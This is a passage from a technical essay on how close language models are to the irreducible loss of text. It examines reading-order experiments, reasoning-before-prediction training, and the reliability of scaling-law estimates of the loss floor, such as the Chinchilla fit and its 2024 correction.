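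Papadopoulos and colleagues had also checked the tokenizer's effect by training new tokenizers on reversed French and Greek, and the gap hardly changed. Luo and colleagues also objected that the prime experiment reverses the logic of a calculation rather than the order of its tokens. But as Papadopoulos and colleagues describe it, the backward model reads exactly the same line from the other end, so the entropy is unchanged and the comparison holds.

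Other measures of direction don't give the same bound. *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports lower forward losses when training continues from an existing model, but that model had already trained on forward text. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) distinguishes training a second model backwards from scoring a text and its reversal with one model. A forward model may give reversed text a low probability just because the text is ungrammatical in that order. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) notes that language has different statistical patterns in each direction even though its entropy rate is the same. A predictor that learned the reversed patterns perfectly would have no excess loss.

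### Hard to compute or hard to learn

A gap proves that the worse model has excess loss, but doesn't show why. Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish probabilities that a model can't represent from those it could represent but fails to learn. They don't settle which of these explains the gap in natural language.

One of their experiments shows that the second can happen without any difficult computation. They gave models random strings of 20 bits, each followed by a second string in which every bit recorded whether the sum of a few bits from the first was odd or even. They also flipped 1% of the bits at random. Calculating the first string from the second works the same way but uses slightly more bits per sum, so a computer can do either almost instantly. The forward model learned its task quickly, while the backward model got stuck for a long time on a single missing term.

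Luo and colleagues found a much larger effect when they trained models on tokens in a fixed shuffled order. The losses were far higher than in the forward or backward direction, even though shuffling doesn't change the entropy either. They traced this to differences in how the networks distribute attention over nearby and distant tokens. Some of the difficulty may also be computational, because predicting a word from scattered neighbours means weighing all the ways to fill the gaps. But a large part of the excess could arise because the network is poorly suited to the shuffled order.

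The gap in the 2024 experiments persisted throughout training, and for Greek it was almost the same after a second pass through the data. A brief delay in learning is therefore unlikely to explain it, but a backward model might still catch up with much more training.

The gap of about 2% is therefore weak evidence for hard computation in ordinary text. Reversing a document puts conclusions before their reasons and answers before their questions, so if models of this size got much of their predictive power from calculations that are easy only in the forward direction, we would expect a much larger gap. The gap could still grow as models learn to do more of those calculations.

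### Rule 30 and chess

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes two ordering experiments on data with a clearer computational structure. In one, researchers ran the cellular automaton rule 30 for 8 steps from a random row. A transformer can calculate 8 steps, whereas the networks in their other experiment failed at 48. A model given the starting row before the final row reached a loss equal to the entropy of the data, but a model given the rows in the opposite order did not, and its excess loss persisted as the researchers made the rows longer. Rule 30 is widely believed to be hard to run backwards, although nobody has proved it.

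The paper also proves that a gap exists for any one-way function that pairs each input with a different output of the same length. For strings of n bits, the total time-bounded entropy is higher when the output comes first, by an amount that grows faster than log n. The proof doesn't guarantee a large gap, since log₂ n is only about 20 for a million bits.

The other experiment used games from the chess site Lichess. One model read the moves followed by the final position, and another read the final position followed by the moves. The moves determine the position, so the first model only has to keep track of the pieces to work it out. The second model has to infer which moves could have led to the position. It had a higher loss, as the researchers expected, but it also learned more structure from the data. At small computing budgets the difference disappeared, probably because the models were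 learning only surface patterns that appear in both orders. The smallest language models in the 2024 experiments also had almost no gap, so a small gap can mean that neither model has learned the relevant computation.

### Letting a model reason before it predicts

Researchers can also give a model more computation per token without changing the order. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, trained a model to write out its reasoning before predicting the next token. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason through maths problems, and trained it on the text of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. They left out positions in the text where a smaller model was already confident. At each remaining position, the model made eight attempts, and each attempt received a reward of 1 if its prediction matched what came next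 and 0 otherwise. Training made the kinds of reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely.

They then measured how often the model named the right token in 200 held-out samples, grouping positions by how uncertain the starting model was.

| Starting model's uncertainty (entropy) | Starting model, no reasoning | Starting model, with reasoning | After training to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
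| Above 0.5 | 41.6% | 3.3% | 45.1% |
| Above 1.0 | 29.5% | 1.7% | 33.6% |
| Above 1.5 | 20.4% | 1.4% | 23.8% |

Training the model to reason before predicting raised its accuracy by 3.3 to 4.1 percentage points over the starting model's direct predictions. This made it as accurate as a model more than twice its size that predicted directly. Without this training, reasoning made predictions much less accurate, so the extra computation helped only once the model had learned to use it.

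A gain in accuracy shows that the starting model had some excess loss. Always naming the token with the highest true probability gives the highest possible accuracy. If another predictor with the same information is more accurate on average, the first one must sometimes have given the highest probability to a token that wasn't the most likely, so its probabilities can't have been the true ones.

But reasoning could produce the measured gain in accuracy while removing either very little loss or a lot. Suppose two words have true probabilities of 32% and 28%, and a model gives both about 30% but puts the less likely one very slightly ahead. Choosing the other word would raise accuracy by 4 points, yet the model's excess loss is only 0.002 bits. Now suppose that reasoning raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 99% at 4 positions in every 100 and changes nothing elsewhere. Accuracy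 again rises by 4 points, but the average loss falls by 0.27 bits per token.

The comparison is also flawed because the model that learned to reason had trained on thousands of extra maths solutions, and the starting model had not. Some of the improvement may therefore come from familiarity with how such solutions are written. This would lower the entropy relative to what the model knows, without showing that the starting model lacked computation. A fairer control would train the same model on the same solutions by ordinary next-token prediction. Dong and colleagues trained such a model for another test, where its accuracy on problems with checkable answers fell from 51.2% to 10.7%. They did not include it in the comparison of next-token accuracy.

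*RLP* (2025) describes a method that measures the benefit of reasoning in units of log loss. The model writes a short thought and then predicts the next token. Its reward is

log p(token | text, thought) − log p̄(token | text),

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the same network that predicts without a thought. If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 20%, the reward is 1 bit. A positive average reward on new text would be direct evidence that computation can remove some of the copy's loss. Different thoughts lead to different predictions, and a predictor that averaged their probabilities would do at least as well as the average reward indicates, because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms.

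Both predictions come from nearly the same network, so this comparison keeps the available information almost constant. It could still overstate the benefit of reasoning if training with thoughts made the network worse at predicting without them. The strongest comparison would be with a separate model trained to predict directly, on the same text, until more training stopped helping.

### How much hashes could add to the average

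*From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives hashes and randomly generated API keys (the passwords programs use to identify themselves) as examples of data with almost nothing to learn. Most of these strings are probably noise. A random key has no shorter description, and a page that prints a file's hash rarely includes the whole file. Computation could remove the loss on a hash only when the text also contains the hash's input, or enough information to find it.

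The experiments on reading order and reasoning did not measure how common such cases are, but we can calculate how much they would add to the loss if they made up a given share of the text. A model that guesses a determined 256-bit hash at random has an excess loss of 4 bits per byte on it. For comparison, the 8-billion-parameter forward model in *Reversal Blessing* had a loss of 2.087 nats per token, or about 0.75 bits per byte if a token averages 4 bytes.

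| Hypothetical share of text made up of determined hashes | Excess loss added to the average | As a share of 0.75 bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 byte in 1,000,000 | 0.000004 bits per byte | 0.0005% |
| 1 byte in 10,000 | 0.0004 bits per byte | 0.05% |
| 1 byte in 100 | 0.04 bits per byte | 5% |

That model's reading-order gap is about 0.018 bits per byte. To produce a gap that large, the text would need a determined hash every 14,000 characters, or one every few pages. That is implausibly often for educational web pages, so hashes almost certainly don't explain the gap.

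Easier computations could add more to the loss because they are probably more common. When a model guesses a digit at random that it could have calculated, the guess adds 3.3 bits of excess loss. If one character in 200 were such a digit, learning to calculate them all would lower the average loss by 0.017 bits per byte, or about 2%. A model could therefore get much better at arithmetic while its average loss hardly changed.

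## How scaling-law fits estimate an irreducible loss

Reversing the text or letting a model reason first can show that a model has some excess loss, but not how much. To measure the total, we would need to know the loss of a predictor with no excess. Nobody has such a predictor, so researchers train many imperfect ones, fit a formula for how the loss falls as models and training sets grow, and calculate where the formula levels off.

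Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, introduced the most popular form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants that the researchers adjust to match the measured losses. The second term is the loss due to limited size, and the third is due to limited data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E, the fitted floor, often called the irreducible loss.

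With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues found, the law is

L(N, D) = 1.693 + 406.4/N^0.339 + 410.7/D^0.285

in nats per token. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, this gives 1.69 + 0.36 + 0.48 = 2.53. For Chinchilla, the team's own model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, it gives 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14 = 1.92. According to this formula, unlimited size and data would lower Chinchilla's loss by only another 0.23 nats.

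### How the fit works

Researchers infer E, the irreducible loss, from how improvements shrink as models grow, because no training run measures it directly. When data is plentiful, each tenfold increase in model size cuts the part of the loss above E by the same percentage. The total loss would also fall by that percentage every time if E were zero, but when E is positive it falls by a smaller percentage with each increase.

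Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the law in four steps:

1. Record the final loss of every model.
2. Guess values for the five constants, calculate the loss they predict for each model, and take the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual losses.
3. Turn each difference into a penalty and combine the penalties. The penalty is proportional to the square of the difference up to about 0.1%, and rises only in a straight line after that, so that a few odd runs can't dominate the fit.
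4. Adjust the constants until the combined penalty stops falling.

The search in step 4 can stop at values that are better than nearby values but not the best overall, so the standard procedure repeats it from a grid of 4,500 starting guesses and keeps the best result.

### From no floor to 1.69

The first well-known scaling law for language had no floor. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, give the formula that Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020, which with simpler letters is

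L(N, D) = (A/N^a + B/D)^b.

As N and D grow, this loss falls to zero. A real model's loss can't do that if any text is unpredictable, but a formula can fit existing models and still be wrong about much larger ones.

Later that year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained models on images, videos and computer-generated maths problems. The losses levelled off visibly on some of this data, so they added a constant:

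L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α,

where x is the model's size or the amount of computation used to train it.

The fitted floor is easiest to trust for the smallest images, which were 8 by 8 pixels, because the largest models had almost reached it and estimating it took very little extrapolation. A model predicted each image as 192 colour values, and the floor was 3.12 nats per value, or about 600 nats per image. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives a loss about 0.02 nats per value above the floor, or 4 nats per image. Fitting the loss against computation instead of model size gave nearly the same floor, 3.13 nats per value.

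For maths problems, Henighan and colleagues estimated a floor of 0.28 nats per token when they fitted the loss against model size, but 0.14 when they fitted it against computation. They suspected that weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small, had distorted the second fit.

They also said that for the floor to equal the entropy of the data, a transformer must be able to match the true distribution exactly when the amount of data goes to infinity first, followed by model size and computation. They offered no floor for language. Their formula for language loss was still a pure power law, (N/1.47×10¹⁴)^−0.070, and they said that even the largest language models of the time didn't allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy.

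In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the irreducible loss, E, at 1.69 nats per token and wrote that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". A second fit to the same training runs produced a higher value in 2024, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives 1.69 and describes it as the entropy of natural text.

### A second fit to the same runs

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the original table of losses, so they rebuilt part of it from a chart. The chart showed each run as a coloured point, with the colour indicating the loss. By reading the colours from the image file, they recovered the losses of 245 runs, each to within about 0.01. They set aside five outliers and applied the published procedure to the other 240. The result was

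L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366.

To estimate the uncertainty, they drew 4,000 random samples from the 240 runs, with repeats allowed, and fitted the law to each. This gave a standard error of 0.03 for E, so the original 1.693 is about four standard errors below their estimate.

The original team confirmed that they had averaged the penalties over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that their software stopped searching before it reached the best values. They also rounded the constants too heavily in the published paper. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone raises the third term by about 13% for a typical training set.

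The corrected law also agrees better with other evidence. It implies that the best use of a fixed computing budget is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches two other methods in the original paper and the way the team trained Chinchilla. The original fit implied about 70. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, later tested the original paper's advice in several ways and found that it held up. This agreement isn't evidence for any particular value of the floor, E, because adding the same constant to every loss doesn't change which combination of size and data has the lowest loss.

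The standard error of 0.03 also leaves out some of the uncertainty. The five outliers were large models trained on very little data for their size, and their losses were surprisingly high. When Besiroglu and colleagues included these five of the 245 runs, E rose by more than twice its original standard error, to 1.89, with a new standard error of 0.044.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same law to the losses that Hoffmann and colleagues had measured on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages. This fit forced the two exponents to be equal and gave a floor of 1.87. Fits to one team's experiments have therefore given floors of 1.69, 1.82, 1.87 and 1.89.

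### A lower floor with a smaller exponent

The floor is hard to estimate because the other constants can compensate for a wrong value. Suppose that data is unlimited and that the true losses follow

L = 1.80 + 1.20/x^0.20,

where x is the number of parameters in units of 100 million. A researcher who has trained models of up to 10 billion parameters might instead fit

L = 1.60 + 1.395/x^0.16,

or leave out the floor and fit L = 2.97/x^0.06.

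| Parameters | Floor 1.80, exponent 0.20 (true) | Floor 1.60, exponent 0.16 | No floor, exponent 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.000 | 2.995 | 2.970 |
| 1 billion | 2.557 | 2.565 | 2.587 |
| 10 billion | 2.278 | 2.268 | 2.253 |
| 1 trillion | 1.990 | 1.920 | 1.709 |
| Unlimited | 1.800 | 1.600 | 0 |

The first two formulas differ by at most about 0.01 nats between 100 million and 10 billion parameters, although their floors are 0.2 nats apart. With a lower floor, the power law has to cover more of each loss. If the floor is 1.80, the loss above it falls by 60% over this range, from 1.20 to 0.48. If the floor is 1.60, the loss above it falls by only 52%, from 1.40 to 0.68, and a power law with a smaller exponent fits that slower fall almost as well.

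Repeated runs of the Greek models in the reading-order experiments differed by about 0.005 nats by chance alone. With that much noise and only a few runs, a researcher would struggle to tell the first two formulas apart. Even the formula with no floor is wrong by at most 0.03 nats, or about 1%, within the range, so a law without a constant could easily have looked adequate in 2020.

The two Chinchilla fits show the same pattern. The original has the lower floor and the smaller data exponent, 0.285 compared with 0.366.

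| Parameters and training tokens | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million and 8 billion | 2.804 | 2.806 |
| 1 billion and 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion and 200 billion | 2.106 | 2.131 |
| 70 billion and 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 |

The two formulas are practically identical for the smaller models. Using all 240 runs, Besiroglu and colleagues still showed that the corrected constants fit significantly better. But that comparison assumes the form of the law, and a different form could level off at a different loss.

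*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) uses another form, which raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power before adding E. On one large set of training runs, this roughly halved the error for models inside the fitted range, from 0.77 to 0.41. For models far outside the range, the error fell only from 2.46 to 2.32, a difference no larger than the uncertainty in either figure. The better fit therefore did little to improve extrapolation, which the estimate of the floor depends on.

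Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how far nearly equal fits can diverge. Their method divides the possible constants into regions instead of searching from a grid of guesses. It calculates the lowest penalty that constants in each region could achieve, and discards the region if that penalty is higher than the best fit's so far. This guarantees a result close to the true optimum. In an artificial example, they found two fits with penalties within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the computation of the largest run, the two fits' estimates of the computation needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

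They also examined four real sets of runs, including the 2024 reconstruction of the Chinchilla data. Fits at least as good as the one the standard procedure returned disagreed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this disagreement arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit, with penalties 2% to 180% above the minimum, so a better search would narrow the range somewhat. But in the artificial example both fits were already almost optimal, so better optimisation can't fully solve the problem. Larger models can help more, because the competing curves separate as they approach their floors.

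### Floors from recent models

The newest estimates use much larger models than Hoffmann and colleagues had. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) studied small models that read educational web pages one byte at a time, with at most 512 bytes of context. It estimated the irreducible loss in that setting at 0.593 bits per byte by extrapolating jointly from the losses of publicly released models under the same restriction. The lowest loss any model had achieved there was 0.638, by Kimi-K2-Base, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

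They repeated their analysis with each number as the floor. As in the invented example, the higher floor came with a larger exponent, 0.199 compared with 0.187. On a related set of 78 averaged results from the small models, the fitted law's typical error was 0.0193 bits per byte with the lower floor, 0.0200 with the higher one, and 0.0191 when they fitted the floor as well. These errors are so close that the losses give hardly any basis for choosing between a floor of 0.593 and one of 0.638.

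Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe more fully how they estimated a second floor, for web pages collected in August 2026. They chose recent pages to reduce the chance that the models had already seen them in training. Their data came from 28 groups of models in five families, including Pythia and Qwen. Each group contained similarly sized models from separate training runs.

The method relies on the fact that combining the predictions of several models usually lowers the loss, because their individual errors partly cancel. The researchers measured this reduction for each group and found that it shrinks with size according to its own power law. They then assumed that a group's average loss is

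L(N) = E + A/N^α + c/N^γ,

where the last term is the part that combining models can remove and the middle term is the part of the excess loss that it can't. Each family has its own A, α, c and γ, but all five share the same E, since they are predicting the same text. The fit proceeds as follows:

1. Fit c and γ for each family from the measured reductions, which don't depend on E, and keep them fixed.
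2. Pick a candidate value for E.
3. Find the A and α for each family that best match the average losses, and record the remaining squared error.
4. Repeat for other candidates. The one with the smallest error is the estimate, and every candidate whose error is within about 26% of the smallest stays in the range.

Sharing one floor across all five families helps because a value that fits one family by accident is unlikely to fit the other four. The best value was 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.352. The researchers call this a sensitivity range rather than a confidence interval because the calculation behind the 26% cut-off assumes more about the errors than they could justify.

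They then lowered the top of the range to 0.334, the loss that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had achieved on the same pages. Any model's loss is an upper limit on the conditional entropy, apart from sampling error and any text the model has memorised. The fit alone had allowed an irreducible loss higher than the loss this model had already reached.

An estimated floor for C4 illustrates this danger. In one comparison, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used an earlier estimate of 0.437 nats per byte as the floor, but their own measurements include a loss of 0.417 on C4 by the model GLM-4.5-Base. C4 dates from 2019, so the model may have memorised some of the pages, but its loss was still below the supposed floor.

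### Comparing the estimates

If a token averages four bytes, the original floor of 1.69 nats per token equals 2.44 bits per token, or 0.61 bits per byte. The corrected floor of 1.817 nats per token equals 2.62 bits per token, or 0.66 bits per byte.

Four bytes per token is an assumption. On the web pages from August 2026, the Pythia models' tokens averaged about 4.7 bytes, and at that length 1.69 nats per token would be 0.52 bits per byte. This change in token length affects the result more than correcting the Chinchilla fit did.

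The 0.593 from 2026 doesn't confirm the 0.61 from 2022, because the two figures describe different text. The 0.593 also applies to a predictor that sees at most 512 bytes, less than a page, and a shorter context usually means a higher entropy. Kimi-K2-Base had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte in the 512-byte setting but 0.491 on the recent web pages, where it could use up to 1,024 tokens. Both the kind of text and the context length changed, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from each.

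In the table, the figures in the last column assume four bytes per token where the original unit was nats per token.

| Source | Date | Data | Value of the floor | Uncertainty | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 2020 | Language | None in the formula | – | – |
| Henighan and colleagues | 2020 | Images of 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 nats per colour value | 3.13 when fitted against computation | Not text |
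| Hoffmann and colleagues | 2022 | More than 400 language-model runs | 1.69 nats per token | Unreliable, as the search stopped early | 0.61 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 2023 | C4 web pages | 1.87 nats per token | – | 0.67 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2024 | 240 of the 2022 runs | 1.817 nats per token | Standard error 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2024 | The same runs and five outliers | 1.89 nats per token | Standard error 0.044 | 0.68 |
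| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | 2026 | Released models with 512 bytes of context | 0.593 bits per byte | At most 0.638, the best loss achieved | 0.59 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | 2026 | Web pages from August 2026 | 0.317 nats per byte | 0.260 to 0.334 | 0.46 |

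## Whether the fitted floor is the entropy of text

Hoffmann and colleagues thought that the fitted floor, E, should equal the entropy of natural text. If it does, about nine-tenths of Chinchilla's predicted loss is noise, which strongly supports the irreducible entropy objection. But E could also be just the loss that one family of models approaches on one dataset. In that case, a better predictor might be able to remove a good deal of it.

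### Two readings of E

Theoretical papers tend to treat E as the entropy of text. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) starts from the identity that loss equals conditional entropy plus KL divergence, and derives a scaling law in which the KL term goes to zero as models and datasets grow. This leaves only H(Y|X), the entropy of the output Y given the input X.

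Majumdar's derivation rests on assumptions that guarantee models can reach H(Y|X). It supposes that each pattern in the data takes a finite amount of model capacity to represent, and that models learn these patterns at the same rate as kernel ridge regression, a well-understood statistical method. Under these assumptions, a large enough model with enough data learns every pattern. The derivation doesn't include computing time.

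An appendix does acknowledge that an input can determine an output that is still intractable to compute, as when a hash is followed by its plaintext. Majumdar defines a task's "reliability ceiling" as the share of the uncertainty about the output that the input resolves. For the hash this is 100%, yet no feasible model would find the plaintext. The paper also divides H(Y|X) into a part that extra context could remove, such as facts from a database, and a part that reflects differences of taste. Neither part covers computational difficulty, because entropy doesn't measure it.

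Jeon and Van Roy similarly call all the loss above the entropy "reducible error", meaning that more data and a larger model can remove it. Their learner performs perfect Bayesian inference, limited only by its model size and the amount of data. In their worked example, a network of width n learns from data produced by an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. They prove that the learner's excess loss falls to zero as first the dataset and then n grow without limit. But anyone who knows the network that produced the data can calculate the true probabilities quickly, so prediction in this example is easy once the learning is done.

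Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, also take the constant to be the entropy of language. This assumes that a model learns the distribution perfectly as its size and its dataset grow together, as they note in a footnote. They add that the constants in a scaling law hold only for a specific architecture and training method. That restriction fits the other reading of E better, since the entropy of a text can't depend on which network is trained on it.

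The two readings coincide only under Henighan and colleagues' condition that a transformer exactly matches the true distribution when first data, and then model size and computation, become unlimited. The fitted E must also be the correct limit of the loss, which requires the formula to hold far beyond the largest model in the fit.

### Two formulas for the same code

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, show how much the floor can depend on the formula. They trained 117 models on public code from GitHub, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion training tokens. The Chinchilla form gave

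L(N, D) = 0.2193 + 534.4/N^0.4853 + 76.07/D^0.2983,

so its floor is 0.2193 per token.

They also fitted a newer formula called the Farseer law, which has nine constants instead of five. In place of a fixed floor it has a term that depends on the size of the model. For code, this term came out as

exp(−0.0047 × N^0.239 − 0.8188),

which falls to zero as N grows. The formula didn't force this result. If the exponent on N had come out negative, the term would have levelled off above zero. The rest of the formula is a data term that also vanishes when data goes to infinity first, as in Henighan and colleagues' condition. (If model size goes to infinity first, a loss of 0.0000008 remains, which is the figure that Luo and colleagues derive.)

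The Farseer law fitted the 117 losses slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% compared with 1.03%. Its four extra constants could explain the improvement, so its predictions for three runs that used more compute and were outside the fit are a better test. The last three rows of the table follow from the published constants.

| Parameters and training tokens | Measured loss | Farseer law | Chinchilla form |
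|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion and 127 billion | 0.257 | 0.259 | 0.266 |
| 2.27 billion and 341 billion | 0.254 | 0.253 | 0.262 |
| 1.34 billion and 567 billion | 0.259 | 0.256 | 0.263 |
| 10 billion and unlimited | – | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 1 trillion and unlimited | – | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Unlimited and unlimited | – | 0 | 0.22 |

The Chinchilla form overestimated all three losses, by 1.7% to 3.5%, as we would expect if its floor was too high. The Farseer law was within about 1% each time. This is fair evidence that the entropy of code is below 0.2193, but it is indirect, because even the lowest measured loss was above that number.

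The Farseer fit is much weaker evidence for a floor of zero. For a model with a trillion parameters, the formula has a data exponent of only about 0.009, so halving its data term would take roughly 10³² times as much data, which is far too much for anyone to test. The same 117 losses are therefore compatible with either a floor of 0.22 or no floor. The three test runs don't settle which is right, because none had more than twice the parameters or five times the training data of the largest runs in the fit.

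### Prefixes that occur only once

Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a floor near zero. When a model predicts the next token from the previous 4,095, almost every such context occurs only once, even in a corpus of trillions of tokens, and so has exactly one continuation. The entropy of the observed next-token frequencies, called the empirical entropy, is therefore close to zero.

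They accept that an idealised, endless source of text might have positive entropy. But they suggest that a formula with a floor at or near zero may still describe long-context models more accurately, because these models learn from finite collections of text.

The same reasoning would give coin flips an entropy of zero. In a record of a trillion fair flips, the chance that any sequence of 100 flips occurs twice is less than one in a million. Every sequence of that length therefore has one continuation in the record, so the empirical entropy is zero, even though a predictor still loses 1 bit on every new flip.

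Empirical entropy is the right minimum for a predictor that memorises a corpus and then predicts it, like the one that had memorised the internet. But Luo and colleagues measured the models' losses on 6.3 million tokens of private code, after checking it for overlap with the training data. None of the models saw the whole training corpus even once. E is the loss that remains as the number of training tokens grows without limit, so in that limit there is no finite corpus to memorise. The argument depends on confusing the empirical entropy of the training data with the true entropy of new code, so the case for a lower floor has to rest on the three predictions.

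### A positive floor where the true limit is zero

A fitted curve can also have a floor when unlimited scale would reduce the loss to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI's work on the internal states of GPT-2 and GPT-4. As a language model processes a token, it produces long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct such a list from a few components, called latents. It might have millions of latents but use only 32 of them for any one token. Its loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, divided by the squared error of always guessing the average list.

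The researchers were initially unsure whether to expect any irreducible loss. An infinitely wide autoencoder could have a latent for every possible list, so it could reconstruct each one perfectly using a single latent. But adding a constant to the power law substantially improved their fits. With 32 latents active at a time, their formula for GPT-4 levels off at about 0.20, a fifth of the error of guessing the average, however many latents the autoencoder has in total.

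Gao and colleagues suggest that the lists may contain some unstructured noise, and that adding latents reduces the loss from this noise extremely slowly. Noise that varies independently in hundreds of directions is very hard to cover with a fixed set of points. In 768 dimensions, as in the smallest GPT-2, halving the distance from a typical point to the nearest latent would take more than 2⁷⁰⁰ times as many latents. This part of the loss would approach zero as the number of latents grew without limit, but it would look constant over any range that researchers can test.

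Inferring the entropy of text from a language model's fitted floor, E, has the same problem, although an autoencoder's squared error is not direct evidence about that entropy. If some part of a language model's excess loss falls by only 1% with each tenfold increase in size, a fit to models spanning a thousandfold range of sizes will include nearly all of that part in E.

### A different minimum for each length of context

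Even a predictor with no excess loss has a different minimum for each amount of context. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write Hₙ for the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. They propose that it approaches a limit as a power law,

Hₙ − H∞ ∝ 1/n^γ,

where H∞ is the entropy given unlimited context. They estimated γ at 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT models, and 0.265 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. With these exponents, doubling the context removes 17% to 20% of the gap between Hₙ and H∞.

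A model's training loss averages over every position in its context window, including the earliest ones, where there is almost no preceding text. The lowest possible loss for a window of T tokens is therefore the average of H₁ to H_T, which is higher than H_T. If the power law held throughout a long window, this average would be 36% to 48% further above H∞ than H_T is. So even if every other assumption holds, E is an entropy for one window length, and a model with a longer window could achieve a loss below E.

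The theory also suggests that a fit may find the wrong minimum for the model's context window. Before a model can use a distant token, it needs enough data to detect correlations at that distance. By the paper's estimates, ten times as much data lets a model use a context between three and four times as long. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that most of the benefit of extra data comes from this longer context. While the usable context is much shorter than the window, the loss falls towards H∞. Once the usable context fills the window, the loss must level off at the higher minimum for that window. A researcher who fits only the earlier part of the curve could get a value of E lower than any loss a model with that window can reach.

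This is speculative for large models, because the usable contexts in these experiments were only a few tens of tokens long. Over that range, multiplying each loss by a power of n was enough to line up the curves for different values of n, without subtracting any H∞. The data therefore contained little information about the value of H∞.

### Separating entropy from excess

Suppose a model gives each of four words a 25% probability, and one of them comes next, so the model's loss is 2 bits. If the four words really were equally likely, all 2 bits were noise, but if the context determined the word, all 2 bits were excess loss. Arora and Goyal point out that nobody can tell these cases apart from the model's loss alone. In their view, estimating the excess requires estimating the entropy of text, and that requires asking humans.

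In a well-known sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Readers know at once that "they" means the councilmen, so the answer to who feared violence has practically no entropy. Language models from around 2016 assigned about equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators, so they lost about 1 bit on the answer, practically all of it in excess of the entropy.

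Asking people works well when they know the answer. When they are unsure too, the model's loss could be noise, or it could come from a computation that neither the people nor the model can do. For example, if a text gave a ten-digit product followed by one of its prime factors, people asked to predict the factor would give many different answers, and the spread of those answers would greatly overestimate the entropy.

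A scaling law seems to offer another way to separate excess loss from entropy, because only excess loss should shrink as models grow. Arora and Goyal use the law this way to explain why a tiny drop in loss can bring a large change in behaviour. They say that most of the loss is entropy and that a tenfold increase in both parameters and data roughly halves the rest. Their explanation holds even if part of the fitted floor, E, is excess loss, because it depends only on how the shrinking part changes. But they have no independent evidence that E is entropy. That follows only from the assumption that growing models eventually learn the distribution perfectly.

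### Random bits and pseudorandom bits

A thought experiment with two large collections of million-bit documents shows why this assumption matters. In one collection, every bit is a coin flip. In the other, a program has drawn a new 128-bit key for each document and used the AES cipher to stretch it into a million bits. A research team trains hundreds of models of various sizes on various amounts of each collection and fits a scaling law to the losses.

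If AES is secure, the two sets of losses will be practically the same. Fortnow's theorem already implies that the best feasible model of pseudorandom text is a model of coin flips. A more direct argument also covers what happens during training. Training a model on a collection and measuring its loss is a computation that the team can actually carry out. If it gave noticeably different losses for the two collections, it would be a fast test for telling the generator's output from coin flips, and no such test exists for a secure generator. (The definition concerns one document at a time, but replacing the documents one by one, as in the hybrid strings of Yao's result, extends it to whole collections.)

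Adding data shrinks any extra loss from accidental patterns in small training sets, and the fitted floor is about 1 for both collections.

| | Coin flips | Pseudorandom bits |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss of any feasible model, per bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Fitted floor E | About 1 bit | About 1 bit |
| Conditional entropy | 1 bit | 0.000128 bits |

E equals the entropy of the coin flips but is about 7,800 times the entropy of the pseudorandom bits. Better statistics can't correct this, because the losses are the same for both collections. Any formula and any search method will give both the same floor, with the same small standard error, and more training runs will only make that error smaller.

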